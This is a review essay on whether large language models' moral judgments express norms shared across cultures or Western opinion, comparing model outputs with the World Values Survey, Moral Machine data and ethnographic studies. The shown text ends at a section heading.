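# Whether language models' moral judgments reflect a cross-cultural core or one culture's morality

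## The question and the human surveys used to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to requests. People all over the world use them, sometimes to ask moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether it is acceptable to end a marriage, or what adult children owe their parents. The replies often contain a judgment. Since about 2022, researchers have put moral questions to models in bulk and compared the answers with surveys of human opinion from dozens of countries to find out whose morality, if anyone's, the answers express.

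In the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in national samples, interviewers read out a list of acts and ask respondents to rate each one from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The acts include divorce and taking a bribe while on duty. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate these two acts without naming a country, and it gives bribery a 1 and divorce an 8.

On the shared-core view, models' moral judgments mainly reflect norms that most human societies hold. A supporter of this view would expect the 1 for bribery but give less weight to the 8 for divorce, since there may be no worldwide norm on divorce for a model to have learned. On the Western-opinion view, the judgments mainly reflect the opinion of Western, largely English-speaking populations. Westerners condemn bribery too, so the divorce score is a better test of this view. It should be close to the Western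 average and far from the average in countries where most people disapprove of divorce. On the no-population view, the answers match no human population, or are too unstable to count as a moral outlook. Its supporters would look for a divorce score higher than the most permissive country's average, a pair of scores that no country combines, or an 8 that changes to a 4 when the researcher rewords the question.

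A model's judgments about bribery alone therefore cannot show whether the shared-core view or the Western-opinion view is correct. The answer could also differ by topic, since a model could express a nearly universal norm about theft and a Western one about divorce.

Some philosophers have argued that a moral core exists. The American philosopher Bernard Gert argued that thoughtful people everywhere rely on a common morality, a short list of rules such as not killing, not causing pain, not deceiving and keeping promises. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* shaped the teaching of medical ethics, make a similar claim about the norms that all morally serious people accept. They build four principles on it: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Their claim is hard to test because a person who sees nothing wrong with killing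 would not count as morally serious. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* nevertheless proposes testing it with the tools of moral psychology, on the reasoning that if these values are universal, evolution has built them into people, who should then recognize violations almost at once. The shared-core view needs only an empirical claim of this kind, that nearly all societies hold certain norms.

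### Three things a study can measure

A model's own verdict is the answer it gives when the prompt names no country and assigns no role, as in "Is divorce ever justifiable?" The verdict may change when a user asks the same question in German or Swahili, even without mentioning Germany or Tanzania, and a study of that difference measures the effect of language. "How do most people in Egypt judge divorce?" is a request for an estimated norm. Answering it well requires knowledge of Egypt, as it would for an anthropologist, but doesn't require the model to give its own opinion. In cultural prompting, a closely related method, the researcher tells the model to answer as an average person from a named country.

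Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, gave models sentences that began with a country and an act, such as getting a divorce, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to an approving and a disapproving ending. This measures the models' estimate of a country's norm. They also ran the test without naming a country, which comes closer to measuring the models' own verdict. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, so their design measures the effect of language.

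Confusing these measurements leads to bad inferences. A model that describes Egyptian opinion accurately may still give an Egyptian user a moral judgment typical of Californians when the question names no country. A model that gives the same judgment in every language may have learned a universal norm, or it may be repeating an opinion from English-language text in every other language.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and a moral verdict could come from any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of writing, much of it in English. Instruction tuning then trains it on sample requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. In training on human feedback, people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. A lenient verdict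 on divorce, for example, could come from web pages in the pretraining data, from the people who wrote the sample replies, or from raters following a company's guidelines.

### The survey instruments

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, has 19 justifiability items, numbered Q177 to Q195. Five concern dishonesty or theft: claiming benefits without entitlement, dodging a fare, stealing property, cheating on taxes and taking a bribe. Six concern sex and family life (homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage and casual sex), and three concern ending a life (suicide, euthanasia and the death penalty). The remaining five concern violence, from parents beating children to terrorism. The survey aims for representative national samples, and its teams collect answers in person, by telephone, on paper or online.

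A country's score on an item is the average of its respondents' answers. Ramezani and Xu worked with 55 countries and converted the scale to run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). For a ten-point item, this means subtracting 5.5 and dividing by 4.5, so a country average of 3.25 becomes −0.5. In the raw data, interviewers enter "don't know" as −1 and a refusal as −2, and researchers have to remove these codes before averaging. The World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States has 2,596 entries on the death penalty, with a lowest value of −2, while the World Values Survey (2023) file for Iraq has 1,200 entries on the same item and none of these codes.

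Averaging hides disagreement within a country. If half the people in one country answer 5 on abortion and half answer 6, while in another country half answer 1 and half answer 10, both countries average 5.5, although opinion is moderate in the first and sharply divided in the second. A model that answers 5.5 would match the second country's mean, but nobody there gave an answer close to it. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge this weakness, and also that a country is a crude stand-in for a culture. The setting of the interview can also affect the answers. World Values Survey interviewers record whether other people were near enough to follow the conversation, which is useful for sensitive items such as whether a man may beat his wife.

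The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran a narrower survey in 2013. It covered 40 countries and eight topics: extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality, abortion, sex before marriage, drinking alcohol, divorce and contraception. Respondents could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The third option is useful and has no counterpart in the World Values Survey, but researchers tend to lose it when they turn the answers into numbers. On the −1 to 1 scale that Ramezani and Xu used, "not a moral issue" falls in the middle. A country where everyone says contraception is not a moral issue therefore scores the same as one split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable. Pew's list also leaves out theft, fraud and violence. Only extramarital affairs, which break a promise, resemble anything in the rules Gert had in mind, so the Pew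 data are much better suited to finding a Western lean than a shared core.

Some researchers place models on a map of cultural values instead of comparing them item by item. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used World Values Survey answers to plot countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, which favor tolerance, trust and political participation. Protestant Europe is in the most secular and self-expressive corner, and African and Islamic countries are mostly toward the opposite corner. Answers about abortion help determine a country's position on the traditional-secular axis, and answers about homosexuality help determine its position on the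 survival-self-expression axis. A finding that a model is near Sweden on the map therefore partly overlaps with a finding that it shares Swedish views of homosexuality.

Psychologists often prefer the moral foundations questionnaire. It is based on the theory that moral concern comes in several distinct kinds, and *Separate and unequal* lists the current six: care, equality, proportionality (giving people what their contribution deserves), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well a series of statements describes them, and their average rating for each kind of concern is their score on that foundation. The scores show how much weight a person gives each concern but not how they judge any particular act, so two people with identical purity scores may still disagree about divorce. For a long time this questionnaire and the World Values Survey went to different people. UK WVS's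 *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes how the British survey team added the full updated set of questions to its own study, so the two instruments can be compared within one national sample.

### The Moral Machine and its arithmetic

By far the largest collection of human moral choices comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reported 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The game's website opened in June 2016, at first in English and later in ten languages. A visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

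Each group has between one and five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of six contrasts (human or pet, more lives or fewer, young or old, woman or man, fit or less fit, high or low social status) and one that is entirely random. The program also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas.

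Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each feature, because with so many different dilemmas, raw percentages for any one of them would mean little. The AMCE is the amount by which a feature changes a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varies.

In an invented example, visitors make 400 choices between sparing children and sparing elderly people. In 200 of them, the children cross on a green light and the elderly on red, and visitors spare the children 180 times. In the other 200, the elderly have the green light, and visitors spare the children 120 times and the elderly 80 times. The children survive in 300 of the 400 cases, or 75 percent, and the elderly in 25 percent, so the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same choices give an AMCE for crossing legally. The group on green survives 180 + 80 = 260 times, or 65 percent,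 and the group on red 35 percent, so this AMCE is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Because each age group has the green light equally often, the effect of the light cancels out of the AMCE for youth, and the effect of age cancels out of the AMCE for crossing legally.

In the real data, the AMCE for youth is 0.49. Each choice spares one group and kills the other, so this value means that visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four choices.

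Studies of language models often use these figures in altered form. Jin and colleagues kept the six contrasts between characters and dropped the three features of the situation. They also stress that the data describe what people choose, not what a machine ought to do. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, explain how a rescaled version can be misread. For each preference, the Moral Machine's public portal rescales the scores of 117 countries so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1. On saving more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. Japanese visitors still leaned toward saving the larger group, but less strongly than visitors from any other ranked country, so a score of 0 does not mean indifference.

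The chief weakness of the Moral Machine is that its visitors selected themselves. Most of the roughly 490,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Psychology research draws mostly on WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies, and attracting visitors from around the world does not by itself remove that bias. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the direction and order of the preferences held, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. That is reassuring about the United States, but in a country where few people are online, the young men who play such a game may resemble their American counterparts more than they resemble their own neighbors. If so, the data overstate how similar moral preferences are across countries, and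 with it the support for a shared core.

### Where people agree and where they differ

Moral Machine visitors worldwide had especially strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. According to Ng and Kasneci, preferences on number, age and social status went in the same direction in all 117 countries in the portal. Awad and colleagues found a preference for sparing women in nearly all countries.

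The strength of these preferences varies a good deal, and the variation has a pattern. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, grouped them by the similarity of their nine preferences, and arrived at three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox Europe | Separate subgroups for Scandinavian and for English-speaking countries |
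| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | A much weaker preference for the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France and territories with French influence | A weaker preference for humans over pets, stronger ones for the young, women and the fit |

The differences between countries follow cultural and economic patterns that random noise would not produce. The further a country is from the United States on a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' choices differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Visitors from individualistic cultures put more weight on saving the greater number of lives, and those from collectivist cultures put less weight on sparing the young. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors favored the rich over the poor more strongly.

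The preference for higher-status characters shows that a leaning can be shared without being a shared norm. In each of the 117 countries, visitors leaned toward sparing the character of higher status, typically an executive over a homeless person, but neither Gert nor Beauchamp and Childress would count that as part of common morality. The preference for sparing the young, among the strongest in the data, also conflicts with a 2017 ruling by the German ethics commission on automated driving that a car must not distinguish between people by age. A model that refuses to choose between a child and a pensioner therefore departs from what most visitors chose but agrees with the commission's considered view.

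The older trolley problem shows more clearly that countries can rank moral choices in the same order while differing in how many people endorse each one. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how visitors to the same website judged three versions of the problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track where one person stands. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large man into the trolley's path. Averaged across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

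Support for sacrifice varied between countries, and Americans endorsed it far more often than Chinese or Japanese participants did. Awad and colleagues point out that the United States is near the top of the Western range while China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern one, so the usual comparisons between them exaggerate the gap between East and West. Acceptance of sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. The proposed explanation is that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The sample limits how far the title's word "universal" can be taken. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and they leaned left and secular. The 42 countries include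 none in Africa and only one with a Muslim majority, Turkey.

Anthropologists' records cover societies that websites miss. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to predict that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They then searched the ethnographic record of 60 societies, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to modern states, and extracted 3,460 paragraphs. These contained 962 observations of a people judging one of the seven behaviors morally good or bad, and in 961 of them the behavior was judged good. In the one exception, an ethnographer reported that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft as a show of dominance, though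 seven other passages describe the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

The striking result of 961 out of 962 came from a generous coding method. Coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. Two of the three coders helped write the study, and the independent third at first agreed with them only moderately overall and poorly on fairness, before they discussed their differences. Coverage was also patchy. Coders found approval of respecting property in 90 percent of the societies and of helping kin in 78 percent, but of fair division in only 15 percent. Curry and colleagues reasonably answer that the ethnographers were not looking for these things, so the lack of a mention proves little. Their supplement also cites an older study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement on how far to tolerate various antisocial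 offenses and how to rank them.

The ethnographic study recorded whether a society approved of each of the seven behaviors. It could not record how strongly the society approved, or what people did when two of the behaviors came into conflict. These gaps matter more for judging language models than what the study did record. The authors' impression was that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. If that is right, people in two societies can approve of all seven behaviors and still give opposite advice to a man whose brother has robbed a neighbor.

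The content of the list is also disputed. In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality is wider than cooperation. He argued that people everywhere moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, and would hold a stranger to account for punching someone in the face. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* likewise faults the theory for neglecting disgust, which moral foundations researchers cover under purity. Gert's rules, in turn, omit bravery and deference to elders, which are both among the seven. A model that condemned harm and deceit in every case but treated obedience to elders as optional would therefore have the core by Gert's list but only part of it by the anthropologists' list. Western moral philosophers seldom stress the part it would lack.

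Ramezani and Xu measured how widely country averages spread on each moral topic in the World Values Survey. Countries differ markedly over casual sex and divorce, but much less over violence against other people, which is condemned nearly everywhere. Vauclair and Fischer (2011) had already found that the survey's moral items fall into two groups across cultures: dishonest and illegal acts, such as cheating on taxes or taking bribes, and personal and sexual matters, such as divorce. They argued that whether morality looks universal or relative depends on which group a researcher studies. The choice of items can bias a study of language models in the same way.

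The survey also suggests that "Western opinion" is consistent enough to compare a model with. In Ramezani and Xu's data, average ratings from European countries correlate with those from North American countries at 0.938. Such correlations are high partly because they depend on how countries rank issues relative to one another. If two countries both rate terrorism as far less acceptable than divorce, their ratings will correlate to some extent even if one accepts divorce and the other disapproves of it. The same is true of a country and a model.

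## The case that models have learned norms most societies share

The argument for the shared-core view starts from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text written by people in many societies. Nearly all of those people condemn theft, treachery and murder, but they disagree about divorce and sex before marriage. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passages that judge bribery condemn it, while passages on divorce split evenly. A model that fits this text well will give a condemning word a probability of about 0.95 after "Taking a bribe is" and about 0.5 after "Getting a divorce is". Its probabilities therefore reflect how much the writers agree about each norm, even if nobody labels which norms are widely shared.

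*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) makes a bold, related claim. It argues that a language model is a microcosm of the "social totality", meaning all the history and varied information that give things their meaning in a society. On this view, a model has already grasped morality by the end of pretraining, and a company that later aligns it removes part of that moral outlook and leaves its own peculiar values behind. The argument holds only if the training text represents society faithfully. The paper concedes that it often does not, especially for small communities with little written record.

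If this argument is right, researchers should find that models agree with people about acts that nearly everyone condemns. Larger models should agree more than smaller ones, because they fit their training text more closely. Models from rival companies should also agree on these norms, even if they differ on others.

### Early evidence from BERT and GPT-3.5

Early researchers of shared values often had to rely on agreement among English speakers. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 short examples from people in the United States, Canada and Britain to test whether models could predict what they called widespread moral judgments. They removed scenarios on which raters disagreed and avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They did estimate how often raters in India agreed with the labels, but even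 a perfect score on this test would not show how a model's judgments compare with opinion in Egypt or Japan.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral judgments that a model had picked up from text alone. They used BERT, an early Google model trained on English books and the English Wikipedia. BERT can turn a sentence into a list of hundreds of numbers, which marks a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

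Schramowski and colleagues put 54 verbs into question templates such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?" The language model BERT represented each question as a point, and the researchers averaged the points for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which these averages spread out most. Kill, murder and slaughter lay at one end, and congratulate, compliment and smile at the other. The researchers called this line the moral direction and scored new phrases from −1 to 1 by their position along it. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score depended on more than the verb.

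To see whether people agreed with BERT, the researchers put the same questions to 29 students in Darmstadt, Germany, and 234 paid online workers in ten countries. Most of the online workers were in Brazil, India, Britain, the United States and Canada, and only five were in Ethiopia and Nigeria combined. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online workers' at 0.79.

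These correlations are strong for a model that nobody had taught any ethics, but they depended partly on the choice of verbs. When the researchers picked verbs at random, the resulting line matched human answers only moderately or not at all. Many of the phrases were also easy to judge. On harder ones the two human groups disagreed, and BERT's scores did not fall between theirs. It gave "having a gun to defend myself" −0.7, the same score as the students, while the online workers were evenly split at 0.0. It gave "eating meat" −0.6, against 0.0 from the students and 0.8 from the online workers. Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT may mainly reflect the English-speaking cultures of this century.

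Later research has also found moral structure inside newer models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula can identify the moral foundations from activity in a model's middle layers. This supports the claim that models can learn moral distinctions from prediction alone. It doesn't show whose distinctions they learn, and the same paper notes that training mostly on English text can tilt models toward WEIRD values.

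The most quoted early number comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023). They gave a version of GPT-3.5 sixteen rated scenarios as examples and had it rate 464 others, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. The human ratings came from five earlier psychology papers, and Dillion and colleagues do not report where the raters lived. They caution that such a model is probably most accurate about Western English speakers and cannot stand in for people missing from its training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. The correlation therefore shows that the model closely matched these raters, but it is not evidence of agreement across cultures.

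Both exceptions involve loyalty to one's own side, which is on the anthropologists' list of behaviors that societies everywhere approve of. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, describes models in general as rationalist, consequentialist and focused on avoiding harm. A model with that profile may have learned shared norms about harm better than shared norms about loyalty.

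A high correlation can also hide large disagreements. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are twice as extreme. Matthew Grizzard, who had collected one of the five sets of ratings that Dillion and colleagues used, later checked for this. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that his team compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of two models, the same GPT-3.5 version as in the earlier study and the newer GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

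### Language models in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine offers a harder test because its dilemmas have no obvious answer and its data measure both the direction and the strength of people's preferences. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave written versions of the dilemmas to four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Takemoto described two outcomes in each prompt and asked which was better for autonomous driving, "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 received 10,000 dilemmas and the others 50,000 each.

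Three of the models made a clear choice at least 95 percent of the time, and Llama 2 about 80 percent. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose, so Takemoto left it out. The method can only measure models that rank lives, and it excludes refusals, which some people would consider the right response.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences, favoring humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2 leaned slightly toward saving the smaller group. When Takemoto prompted PaLM 2 to explain its choices, its explanations often cited fewer deaths, even when it had chosen the outcome with more.

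In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) repeated the exercise with 52 models from 2023 and 2024. For five of the nine features, the table gives the AMCE, which measures how much a feature raises a group's chance of survival. A positive number favors the group named on the left.

| Group favored | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | GPT-4 above 0.9; GPT-4o 0.9; later GPT-3.5 versions 0.2 |
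| More lives over fewer | 0.6 or 0.7 | GPT-4 above 0.9; GPT-4o 0.7; PaLM 2 −0.3 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | GPT-4o 0.2; later GPT-3.5 versions about 0 |
| Women over men | 0.1 or 0.3 | GPT-4 0.4; GPT-4o 0.1; Claude 3 Opus 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 or 0.4 | GPT-4 0.6; GPT-4o 0.8; later GPT-3.5 versions about 0 |

Some rows show two human values because the article gives different ones in different paragraphs, so small gaps between a model and people mean little here. Large gaps are easier to understand if the AMCE is converted to a share of choices by adding 1 and halving the result. People, at 0.6, spare the human in 80 percent of the choices between a human and a pet. GPT-4, at above 0.9, does so in more than 95 percent.

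Most of the models favored humans and larger groups, as the shared-core view predicts. Their preferences on other features varied. Claude 3 Opus favored people who were less fit or of lower status, the opposite of the human tendency in both cases. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). A supporter of the view can accept this variation, since few people would include a rule about passengers or athletes in the moral core.

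The results on age fit this case less well. Visitors to the Moral Machine's public portal favored sparing the young in every country, but GPT-4o did so only weakly and the later versions of GPT-3.5 hardly at all. If models absorbed the preferences people share, they should show this one clearly. Either people express the preference less strongly in writing than in their choices on the portal, or later training has suppressed it in the models.

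### Model size and the distance from human preferences

Takemoto compares whole sets of preferences using the straight-line distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For GPT-4o on the five features in the table, using 0.7 and 0.4 as the human values for number and law, the differences are 0.3 for species, 0 for number, −0.3 for age, 0 for gender and 0.4 for law. The squares add up to 0.34, so the distance is 0.58. GPT-4o's preference is stronger than the human one on species and weaker on age, and both differences add the same amount to the sum.

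In the 52-model study, this distance was smaller for larger open models, and those above ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came relatively close to people. Updates to a model did not reliably bring it closer. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then measured 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025, with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. For the commercial models the sizes are outside estimates. The distance D fell with size S according to a power law:

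D ∝ S^(−0.10)

The distance is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so it falls by about 21 percent when size increases tenfold and by 37 percent when size increases a hundredfold. Halving it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many parameters, so halving the distance of a trillion-parameter model would take a model with about a quadrillion. The exponent has a standard error of only 0.01, but size accounts for just half of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale).

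Models that reason at length before answering matched people's moral judgments more closely than other models of the same size. Takemoto's coefficients imply that this advantage shrinks from about 30 percent at one billion parameters to 9 percent at a hundred billion. Release date had no detectable effect after controlling for size, but the models were released over only two years, so an effect would be hard to detect.

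Even the largest models still don't closely match human judgments. Takemoto's simplest fitted line implies a distance of about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters and 0.7 for one with a trillion. A model would have a distance of 0.7 if it missed the human value by 0.24 on each of the nine features.

Larger models also varied less around the trend. Takemoto suggests they may be converging on a more universal moral profile that reflects the diversity of their training data. Alternatively, Takemoto suggests, greater size may just make each model more consistent without leading the models to any one set of values. Takemoto leaves the question to future work.

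The shared-core view depends on the first reading, which the distances alone cannot establish. Two models can both be 0.7 away from people in opposite directions, one showing every preference more strongly than people do and the other more weakly. Showing convergence would require measuring the distance between the models.

Larger models may also come closer to human judgments partly because they answer more consistently. A model that chose by coin toss would have an AMCE of zero on every feature, which would put it about 1.1 or 1.2 away from the human values in the 52-model study. On Takemoto's fitted line, models with fewer than roughly five to ten billion parameters are no closer.

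Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, give an example of haphazard answers. They reran Takemoto's original test on the small Llama 2 and got the same results. But when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. They also found that Takemoto's program had spread the features unevenly between the two positions, so a habit of picking one position could look like a moral preference. The 2026 study generates dilemmas by the same procedure, so its results for smaller models may have the same fault.

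One of Oh and Demberg's results favors the shared-core view, however. When they varied the wording of scenarios in which no values conflicted, accuracy stayed high. We would expect roughly this result from a model that had learned the common norms but had no settled way of ranking them.

### Whose average, and how strong a preference

All these comparisons use the same nine numbers for human preferences, averaged over the Moral Machine's visitors. Like a country's mean on a survey item, this average can hide differences between people, and it gives the most weight to the countries that sent the most visitors. If the preference for the young is 0.6 in one country and 0.2 in another, and nine in ten visitors come from the first, the average is 0.56. A model that had learned only the first country's opinions would then seem to match people worldwide. Takemoto acknowledges that most of the actual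 visitors were Western, and that the distance is measured from this average rather than from any universal standard. A shrinking distance is therefore equally good evidence that models have learned Western opinions. Distinguishing that explanation from shared norms requires country-by-country comparisons, such as those Jin and colleagues made using trolley problems in 107 languages.

The average is also a poor stand-in for a moral core because it includes the visitors' preferences about status and fitness. Under common morality, neither should count, but a model that ignored both would score as less similar to people.

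GPT-4 also exaggerated people's preferences. It scored above 0.9 on both species and number, where people scored about 0.6. The gap on number is probably even larger, because Takemoto's 2024 charts show the human preference when one group has four more members than the other, while the model's figure averages over smaller differences too. People presumably care less about one extra life than about four, so a comparable human figure would be lower.

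Supporters of the shared-core view can explain why models' preferences are more extreme than people's. If 80 percent of people would choose one way and a model always gives the likeliest answer, its AMCE will be 1 instead of 0.6. The model matches the majority's choice but doesn't reflect the minority's. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this. The researchers randomly disabled parts of models as they answered Moral Machine dilemmas, which made the models less certain of their choices and moved those choices closer to people's. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes models' preferences as almost deterministic where people's are graded, but it relies on Takemoto's study of 2023 models, and the newest systems may behave differently.

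This explanation weakens the argument from pretraining, which predicted that a model's answers would be most consistent on shared norms and less consistent on disputed ones. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will be consistent on both. Humans have only a slight preference for sparing women, at 0.1 or 0.3 depending on which of the article's figures one uses, but Claude 3 Opus amplified it to 0.7, sparing the woman in 85 percent of choices. Anyone relying on that consistency alone would conclude that putting women first is a nearly universal norm. Consistency in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

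### Why 75 models are not 75 witnesses

When dozens of models from rival companies favor the larger group, their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared norm than their number suggests. Developers draw on much of the same material, including Wikipedia, collections of books and huge scrapes of the public web. If that text overstates how widely people hold some norm, all the models trained on it will tend to make the same mistake. Takemoto's 75 configurations also count some models twice, once with extended reasoning on and once with it off, and include successive versions of one DeepSeek model.

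If the errors of any two models correlate at r, then by a standard formula n models carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nobody knows r for moral judgments, but if it were, say, 0.5, 75 models would carry about as much information as two independent ones (75/38). Takemoto's statistics account for similarities among models in the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, but not for training text that different families share.

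Some of that text may describe the Moral Machine itself. Takemoto replies that the program can generate so many dilemmas that no model could have memorized the answers. That rules out memorizing individual answers, but a model could still have learned from a news article that people prefer to spare humans, larger groups and the young. Several models show only a weak preference for the young, which is evidence against this explanation, since a model repeating the published findings should have repeated that preference too.

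A supporter can answer that the argument doesn't require the models to be independent, because it is about what their training text contains, and one model is enough to show that. The argument then depends on how well the text represents the world's societies. A better test would be to train separate models on writing from different societies and see which judgments they all share. Agreement among those models would be much stronger evidence than agreement among 75 models that learned largely from the same web pages.

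### Whether there is a core to learn

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the premise behind these arguments, that people build their ethics on a shared human core. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they argue that people hold their own culture's morality as a whole, feel a breach of a purely local rule as keenly as a breach of one found everywhere, and cannot easily tell the two apart. They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished the detailed "thick" morality of a particular culture from a "thin" morality that leaves culture out. In their view, a morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all.

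For example, people argue about even a seemingly uncontroversial aim like preventing AI from killing everyone as soon as it costs money that could go toward caring for the sick.

The best reply is that the shared-core view requires only that moralities overlap. It doesn't depend on how people come to hold the shared norms or whether those norms feel different to them from local ones. Leibo and colleagues come close to granting the overlap. They write that most cultures have many situations in which people are expected to curb their selfishness and cooperate, and suggest that cultural evolution may have favored such expectations because every society has to manage shared resources and provide public goods. Curry and colleagues tested a similar theory on 60 societies. It also matters little here that a person cannot tell local rules from shared ones. Most people learn their morality from one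 culture, but a model's training text comes from many, so the difference can show up in the text even if no individual writer is aware of it.

Leibo and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that the overlap between societies' norms is thin. Even a model that had learned the overlap perfectly could not use it to advise the man whose brother has robbed a neighbor, because the overlap doesn't rank family against neighbor. If the model answers him anyway, the ranking must come from somewhere else, such as the societies that wrote most of its training text or the company that trained it.

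## The case that models repeat Western opinion

Supporters of the Western-opinion view expect a model to give a Western ranking to the man whose brother has robbed a neighbor. Westerners wrote a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. Western companies also built most of the early chatbots, and their staff and raters decided which replies counted as helpful or harmful. If the writers, raters and developers all lean the same way, a model will lean that way too when nobody has told it whose view to take.

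Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, call this "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They point out that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, so little of what these people think can reach a training set. They also warn that societies differ in what they consider harmful, so training a model to avoid harm can add to its Western leaning. They think larger models will not necessarily lose this leaning, because the diversity of the data matters as well as its quantity. Some of the leaning seems to arise before human raters are involved. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that early GPT-3, before extensive fine-tuning, could overwrite or invert the values in a text along predictable cultural lines.

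If this is right, a model's default answers should match American opinion best, and should match a country's opinion less closely the more its culture differs from America's. The same should hold for models built in China if their developers used much the same text and methods.

### GPT's answers and cultural distance from the United States

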